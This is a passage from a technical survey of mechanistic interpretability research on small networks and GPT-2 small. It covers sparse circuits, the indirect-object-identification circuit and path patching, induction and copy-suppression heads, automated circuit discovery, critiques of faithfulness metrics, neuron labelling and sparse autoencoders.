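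The reverse engineering of modular addition is still a success, because researchers can state the algorithm in a few lines and find it in the weights. But it took several papers to explain how the neurons compute the formula, and the explanation for one network did not apply unchanged to others trained on the same task.

### Story writers and a one-layer language model

Unlike adding numbers, writing English may not have a short solution. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed in *TinyStories* (2023) that models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with only one layer, can write fluent children's stories. Such models are an obvious intermediate step towards GPT-2 small. They know very little about the world, so a person might hope to list everything they have learned.

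Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried something like this for individual weights in the MLPs of small models, including one trained on a similar collection called SimpleStories. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. From those passages, a language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

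Only 1.5% of the sampled weights in the ordinary story model reliably passed. In Pythia-70m, a more general model about half the size of GPT-2 small, 0.4% did. The models may still be explainable, because if a model stores its features in superposition, a single weight may take part in many unrelated computations, and one short rule is unlikely to describe it. The test is lenient in one respect, since a rule only has to describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

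Elhage and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that had attention but no MLP. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, their approach becomes impossible once the layer has an ordinary MLP, because the MLP has to be broken into understandable pieces. Turner, Wu and Batson tried to break down an MLP in this way in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, keeping the error as a separate correction, and then calculated the direct effects of tokens, positions and features on one another and on the output.

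They call these effects virtual weights, because the model never stores them separately. For example, the direct effect of one token on the score of another is the dot product of two rows of 256 numbers. The model has about 2 million of these numbers for its whole vocabulary, but they determine 16.8 million token-to-token effects. Training can't set each effect independently, so getting the important ones right leaves others with values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues define **interference weights** as virtual weights that connect interpretable parts but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

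One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the strongest direct connection favours "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, and when it does have an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the model like a program would look for the purpose of this large weight, but it has none. Large weights can also be helpful, as when a feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to tokens that do occur in Chinese.

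To separate the useful weights from the rest, the researchers measured how much each one changed the output, which they call its effectiveness, and estimated for a sample whether each weight lowered or raised the loss. Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of the sampled weights were at least slightly helpful, and even a stricter count left tens of millions of useful weights, more than the original model has parameters.

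The number might be lower in practice. The most helpful 2.4% of the virtual weights provided an estimated 90% of the total benefit, though this estimate could miss the effects of removing many weights together. Turner and colleagues think the main problem is their choice of pieces. A better set might, for example, group tokens by language or part of speech, so that one connection could replace thousands. Until someone finds such a set, an account of every connection in a one-layer model will be longer than the model.

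### Networks trained to be simple

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

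The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average activity. A loss of 0.15 is equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

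The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which the model uses to choose the matching closing mark. A circuit for nested lists averages the number of opening brackets over the text. From this, the researchers predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did similarly capable dense models. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

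Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total number of weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They conclude that the method cannot fully explain frontier models or produce interpretable models that match them in ability.

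Large parts of the sparse models' computation also remain uninterpreted, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges. In the test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, only 15% of the non-zero weights in one of these models and 9.6% in a sparse story model reliably passed, though both shares were far higher than in the dense models.

The small circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on SimpleStories and mostly got smaller circuits too. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 parts and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for a circuit that chose between "he" and "she".

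In another test, Drori used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", always with a man and a woman. The right pronoun matches the first name, but a circuit can also find it by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. The search often found circuits that relied on this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model couldn't have been relying on it, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases. For now, then, a small, readable circuit is weaker evidence of how the full model works than it seems. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, and a stricter search might keep the advantage of sparse models.

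Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model would not explain GPT-2 small, because the two have different weights and the sparse model was forced to avoid the overlapping representations that make GPT-2 small hard to read. The sparse model's mechanisms might still be a useful guide to what to look for, and the success of the long-list trick on dense models suggests that some are shared. Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense one. When they edited the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the edit, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second edit, for predicting colons in code, had a weaker effect. These results concern two chosen behaviours in a four-layer model, and the researchers call them preliminary.

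### Why a smaller network can be harder

The network for modular addition has 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC could not fully explain, but researchers know much more about its algorithm. The difference in tasks is part of the reason. Addition on a clock has a great deal of symmetry, so the same five waves work for every pair of numbers, and anyone can check all 12,769 pairs. The numbers in ARC's lists can take any value, and what the network has to do depends on their order.

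The standard matters just as much. A formula that explained 95% of the variation in the scores was strong evidence for the modular addition algorithm, whereas one that explained 99.2% of the activity of four neurons left the *AlgZoo* network unsolved, because it did not yield an estimate of the network's accuracy. Less demanding questions about a network can sometimes be answered quickly even when others cannot. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* reports that two researchers worked out the mechanism of a small transformer at a hackathon. They could not recover the rule its designer had used to label the training data, and argued that this was practically impossible because the network had never learned it.

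*AlgZoo* draws a pessimistic lesson for large models. Language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC thinks that fully understanding a language model practically requires understanding its tiny networks first. This argument is less persuasive if the goal is only to understand the principles by which a model writes English, since those may not depend on how it would find the second-largest of ten numbers.

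The three networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list come closest here to a fair test of size, because they are judged by the same standard and do similar tasks. ARC fully understood the one with 10 parameters but only partly understood the one with 432, although it believes the field has underinvested in networks like these. The larger network also had to process ten numbers instead of two and take more steps, so even this comparison cannot separate the effect of more parameters from that of a harder task.

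## Behaviours traced through GPT-2 small's attention heads

Much of what researchers know about GPT-2 small comes from taking one behaviour at a time and finding the attention heads that produce it. Wang and colleagues studied the best-documented case, in which the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the sentence. One can solve it by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2 small appears to do something close to this.

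### Path patching

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for heads that affected the parts they had already found. Ordinary ablation is a blunt tool for this, because replacing a head's output can change everything that comes after it. They therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one part on another along a chosen route:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all the activations.
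2. Do the same for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
3. Run the original sentence again, but take one head's output from the second sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiving part would now get as its input.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiving part the recorded input, and let everything after it run normally.

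The receiving part can be the final output or an intermediate input, such as the queries of a later head. If the gap between the raw scores of "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the route carries information that the model uses to choose between them. The researchers averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### From three names to one

In this circuit, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Two other kinds of head produce the same signal in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" then use this information to find "went", and so locate the earlier "John".

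The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to the name mover heads, changing their queries so they attend less to "John". The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy that name to the output. To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

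The signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on is mostly a location. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names or their positions were different. The resulting gap between the two names was roughly

gap ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 if the information about the name itself is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. When only the positions were reversed, the gap fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

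The model also has negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to and so work against the right answer. Its backup name mover heads mostly take over when researchers remove the main ones, which is a form of self-repair. Removing all three main name movers reduced the gap by only 5%.

| Class | Heads |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 |
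| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The table lists 26 heads, as does the full paper. A workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 28, and some later descriptions may have taken that figure from it. The exact total is not very meaningful, since the researchers say they chose the eight backup heads arbitrarily, keeping those whose effect was above 2%.

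### What the account of the names leaves out

The circuit was 87% faithful and passed the minimality test, but failed the hardest completeness test. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative heads, the backups and the weaker induction and duplicate token heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's gap of 3.56, so it was about 97% faithful with half the heads. The simpler circuit therefore looks better on faithfulness alone, but it did worse on the easier completeness tests.

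The account leaves the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first made little difference, but when Wang and colleagues removed all of these together, the gap fell to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name. The heads therefore depend on the MLPs in some way that the paper leaves to future work. It also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Extra sentences that repeated the other name had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and they don't fully understand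 how the model processes the longer text.

### Later years

Indirect object identification mainly requires moving information between positions in the text, which is what attention heads do. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task in which the MLPs do much of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a number above 32. The total probability it gave to valid two-digit years, minus the total for invalid ones, averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

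They used path patching with sentences in which the first year ended in "01", so that almost any ending for the second year was valid. They identified a circuit of seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The last three MLPs then raise the scores of later years, while the layer 8 MLP works mainly through the other three. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the difference in probability was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they swapped these inputs, it dropped to −36.6%.

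Hanna and colleagues also looked inside the MLP in layer 10. Most of its neurons barely mattered for the task, and no single neuron could make the comparison. Each neuron raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years by an amount that depends on the start year. Added together, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of "greater than". But the researchers could not say conclusively how the MLPs make the comparison. The model's internal representations of the years were ordered, which might have explained it, but removing the dimensions that held this order changed the model's performance little.

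The circuit was also useful for other sentences. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of the full model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is any pair of digits, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses its circuit for predicting later years where it gives the wrong answer. If a sentence gives the year a war ended and asks when it started, the model still predicts a later year. It makes the same mistake with years BC. When the text says that one year "is smaller than" another, which the circuit could have handled, the model relies on different parts and repeats the first year. The researchers conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.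 Mapping the circuit let them explain specific errors, but the central calculation remains partly unexplained.

### Induction and succession

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explained induction heads, which continue repeated text, in toy models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the broader claim that these heads play a major role in the general ability of models, including large ones, to learn from the text in their context.

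To find induction heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Random tokens are a good test because the model cannot have memorised what comes next. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct prediction.

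Experiments on other models confirm that induction heads matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of these heads from three models that had to learn artificial sequences from their input. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These results don't show what determines where each induction head attends.

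The most detailed explanations still come from simplified settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) described the structure of the weights that form an induction head in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that just three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence. No comparable analysis exists for heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small, which formed while the model was also learning everything else it needed to predict text.

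Successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They passed each token through the first MLP and then through the head's weights, and checked whether the next item got a higher score than any other in its sequence. A head counted as a successor head if it succeeded for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2 small and in other models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. This finding is some of the best evidence that different language models develop similar parts.

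Their detailed analysis concerns a head in Pythia-1.4B, a model about 11 times the size of GPT-2 small. The head's input contains ten features, one for each possible last digit of an item's place in its sequence, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. Replacing the feature for five with the one for seven made the head predict "eighth" after "fifth", as it would after "seventh". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but only when the new digit was higher. The head has a general bias towards larger numbers, which the ten features don't explain.

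Gould and colleagues then examined what the head does in 128 random passages of ordinary text. Succession accounted for about 38% of the total reduction in loss that the head provided, so tests using only days and months would have missed most of what it does. The head also helped with acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and sometimes copied earlier tokens or predicted a later item in a sequence that wasn't the next one. About 29% of its benefit fitted none of these four categories.

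### One head across all kinds of text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to explain a single head in GPT-2 small, 10.7, over the whole range of text the model was trained on. Head 10.7 is one of the two heads that lower the right answer's score in the Mary-and-John sentences.

Head 10.7 mainly stops the model from repeating words already in the text. In the unfinished phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The same mechanism explains the head's odd behaviour with the names. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The suppression usually isn't enough to change the model's answer.

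Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attended only to that token, the token would be among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that token's key better than any other key. These calculations use idealised inputs, one token at a time, and the researchers found that they don't fully match the head's behaviour in real text.

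They therefore also measured how much of the head they could throw away. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From the output for each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the same token. They replaced everything else with averages and calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions after this replacement, and D_removed is the change after replacing the head's entire direct effect on the output. Both use KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

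McDougall and colleagues describe this as the most comprehensive account so far of one component's role in a language model, and their test covers much more than a single type of sentence. But nearly a quarter of the measured effect remains unexplained, and the account can't be used to predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will act in a given passage. The calculation also takes the predictions of earlier layers as given, so it explains how the head responds to "love" but not why those layers predicted it.

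### Letting an algorithm search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and goes through the connections between heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each with its activity on an altered sentence. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection.

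On the Mary-and-John task, an automated search took eight minutes on one GPU and found nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had found by hand. On the task involving years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of them in the circuit found by hand. This is encouraging, because the search found nothing the researchers had missed.

But the algorithm left out many of the heads, including the negative ones. With a lower threshold, it found these too, along with many others that the original paper doesn't mention. The results also depended heavily on the altered sentences and the measure of success. When Conmy and colleagues set the search to maximise the gap between the two names, some small circuits had gaps above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model. A circuit that outperforms the model on this measure cannot be an accurate description of it. Even a perfect search would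 only produce a list of connections, and a person would still have to work out what they do.

The two circuits found by hand have since become a reference for checking later work. *IBCircuit* (2026) proposes another search method and still tests whether it can reproduce circuits from earlier work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the published roles of the heads as settled when it tests a theory of ablation. Conmy and colleagues had warned that the reference is unreliable, since people probably included some unnecessary connections and missed others.

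The key is also public, which makes it less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover the Mary-and-John circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recited the main classes of heads in the circuit, but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

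### How well the circuits hold up

The 87% faithfulness figure depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. Cutting individual connections instead of replacing whole heads raised the score. The version that best matched the original claim had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Using activity from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Across the methods, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

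The percentage also depends on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps over all sentences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. The percentages for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

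Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps define the task. Replacing activity with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Setting activity to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name is needed. On this view, 87% is a reasonable score for the narrower task and doesn't measure performance on the wider one. The criticism affects the descriptions of individual heads less, because the evidence that name movers copy names, for example, doesn't depend on the faithfulness score.

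*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict tests to circuits. First, a circuit should be as likely to perform better than the full model on a random example as to perform worse. Second, the performance of the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be unrelated to the full model's. Third, each connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random. The circuits for names and for years failed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small toy model passed two, and circuits that researchers had built into tiny models by hand passed all three.

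The two circuits did much better on easier tests. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) adds to the doubts about where a circuit ends. It looks for the smallest set of heads that scores at least 0.9 on the paper's own measure for the names task. Three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, and two are enough in each of five models of the same design that a Stanford project trained with one recipe but different random seeds. This doesn't refute the original 26-head circuit, which was found by asking a different question. But it shows that the number of heads said to do the task depends on the test,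 and can change when the same kind of model is retrained.

The wording of the sentences also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find circuits for one form of the task, keeping 5% of the connections, and scored them on other forms, such as passive sentences or sentences with three people. In one set of tests, the faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42. Some circuits scored below zero even on the form they came from, so the results are evidence against that method at that circuit size, and weaker evidence about the circuit found by hand.

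GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time on the sentences Wang and colleagues used. On the separate set of prompts used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), its accuracy is 79.7%. An explanation of the model should also cover its errors, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the published circuit can explain them.

### How much of the model this covers

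| Behaviour | Parts identified in GPT-2 small | Text tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 26 heads | 15 sentence templates | 87% of the score gap |
| Predicting a later year | 7 heads, 4 MLPs | Sentences about the length of events, and some related ones | About 89% of the difference in probability |
| Continuing repeated text | Mainly heads 5.5 and 6.9 | Random tokens, repeated | Among the strongest heads for this behaviour |
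| Naming the next item | At least one head | Eight kinds of sequence | Right for more than half of the tokens |
| Suppressing repetition | Head 10.7 | Web text like the training data | 76.9% of the head's direct effect |

The circuits for names and years share heads 5.5 and 6.9 and together contain 31 of the model's 144 heads, or about 22%, including the heads for induction and copy suppression. A head counts towards this share if it has at least one known job, even if the rest of what it does is unexplained. The share also depends on whether we count heads or pairs of a head and a position in the sentence. The 26 heads for names are 18% of all heads, but they are active in the circuit only at certain words, so they account for only 1.1% of the possible pairs.

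Explaining what a head does on one task doesn't fully explain the head. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 continue repeated text, help to locate a repeated name, and pass on the start year of a war. A single description may cover all three behaviours, but none of the circuits provides it. Researchers did find a single description for head 10.7. The label "negative name mover" accurately described what the head did in the Mary-and-John sentences, but would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in a passage with no names.

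These experiments tend to produce labels that are too narrow. Averaging over similar sentences hides anything a head does the same way in all of them, so researchers can find those functions only by testing the head on other text. Head 10.7 is the only one of the 31 in the two circuits for which these studies measured how much of its effect on ordinary text the proposed explanation covers.

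## Attempts to label every part of GPT-2 small

An inventory starts from the model's parts instead of a behaviour, and tries to give each part a label that holds for all kinds of text. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 6,100 hours to label them all, or roughly three working years. Researchers have therefore used language models to write most of the labels, or have labelled only a sample by hand.

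### Automatic descriptions of neurons

The best-known inventory of neurons is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The project scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6% of the total, had a correlation of at least 0.8 and counted as high-scoring, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

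The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting. The low scores are partly due to GPT-4's limits as a labeller, since humans wrote better descriptions and GPT-4's scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions. The method also worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. The share of well-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL may therefore understate the share the same method would find in GPT-2 small.

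Even the high-scoring descriptions were unreliable. Huang and colleagues checked 300 randomly chosen descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and also collected text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

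Each description was scored on only ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random, so a wrong description can still score well. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The word "2001" is so rare in ordinary text that it probably won't appear in any of the ten passages, in which case the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

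Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could help someone find the neurons that the model uses for a concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activity with their activity on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which together feature in 27% of the descriptions. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked much better, so the descriptions left out information that was available from the neurons' activity. But the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer as intended.

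A good description of when a neuron is active would still leave out its effect on later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might help to predict a capital letter or to count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If separately trained models all develop the same neuron, that neuron probably does something useful and may be easier to label. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five replicas of GPT-2 small, trained from different random starting values. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text. They matched each neuron in the first replica with the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

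With so many candidates, some high correlations will arise by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons, and calculated

excess correlation = average of (ρ_neuron − ρ_mixture)

where ρ_neuron is the best correlation with a real neuron, ρ_mixture is the best correlation with a random mixture, and the average is over the four other models. They counted a neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

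In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons, or about 1,500, were universal. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, only 1.23% were. This may be because GPT-2 small is unusual rather than because larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, since Pythia 160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, had 1.26%.

The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. The researchers wrote several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activity a simple label explained. The most common type was active for one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found neurons that responded most strongly to the letter alone and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. The activity of other neurons depended on whether the previous token contained a comma, the position in the text, or whether the passage was about medicine. Most of these examples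 come from GPT-2 medium.

Gurnee and colleagues also worked out how some neurons affect the output, which the descriptions of GPT-2 XL had left out. One neuron raises the scores of all the years from 1700 to 2050, and another lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. Neurons that raise the scores of a group of tokens become more common through the second half of the model, but near the end, neurons that lower them are more common.

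An "entropy neuron" in the last layer changes how certain the model is of its prediction but hardly changes the ranking of tokens. It adds a large vector to the residual stream, in a direction that has little direct effect on the scores computed from the final table of token embeddings. But the model rescales the stream by its overall size before computing those scores, so the large vector shrinks everything else in the stream. This moves the scores closer together and lowers the probability of the top token. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found a pair of neurons with opposite effects, one making the model less certain and the other making it more certain. They also found cases in which turning up an entropy neuron made the model more certain, so this account is probably incomplete.

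*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models and found that over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

Some of the other 96% of neurons in GPT-2 small may still be readable, since a neuron can have a clear job that no other model gives to a single neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used a different method to find readable neurons in the model's first layer. It combined several heads that spread their attention broadly to form a simple summary of the surrounding text, then looked for neurons that depended on that summary. One distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. But both studies started with the neurons most likely to be readable, so neither gives an estimate for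 the whole model.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The trouble with neurons led many researchers to look for other units, although Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and others have recently revived the case for neurons in newer models. The main alternative has been the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a learned dictionary. It takes a vector of activations, x, and calculates

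f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f

The vector f has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and most of these numbers should be zero. W_D stores a direction for each entry, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active entries. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the usual loss function for training on GPT-2:

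L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of all the entries, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A higher λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse also makes strong features look weaker and drops faint ones. Suppose that x is exactly s times the direction of one entry, and that this direction has length one. If the entry's activity is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 is recorded as 2.5. A feature of strength 0.4 is not recorded at all, because the best value would be negative and ReLU does not output negative values.

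Training uses no labels. It produces a list of numbered directions, and a person or a language model must then read the text that activates each one and decide what it represents.

### Dictionaries for the attention layers

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained a dictionary for each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. Each dictionary took as input the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, joined into one list of 768 numbers. The researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen entries per layer, excluding any that were never active, and judged whether each had a clear meaning.

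| Layer | Average number of active entries | Loss recovered | Entries judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

Kissane and colleagues could interpret 80% of the entries on average. This is far higher than OpenAI's figure for neurons, but the two are not directly comparable, because Kissane and colleagues judged whether an entry had a clear meaning, while OpenAI tested how well a written description predicted activity. The samples were also small. If 24 of 30 sampled entries are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share of the whole layer runs from about 63% to 91%.

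Researchers have tested some entries more thoroughly. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues studied an entry that is active when "board" should come next because the text is repeating itself, as in "blackboard" followed later by another "black". They wrote a program to detect this pattern and compared its output with the entry's activity. Strong activity nearly always matched the pattern. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the pattern occurred but the entry was inactive, and in all of them "board" would have been a poor prediction. This is good evidence for the label, but getting it required a separate investigation of one entry.

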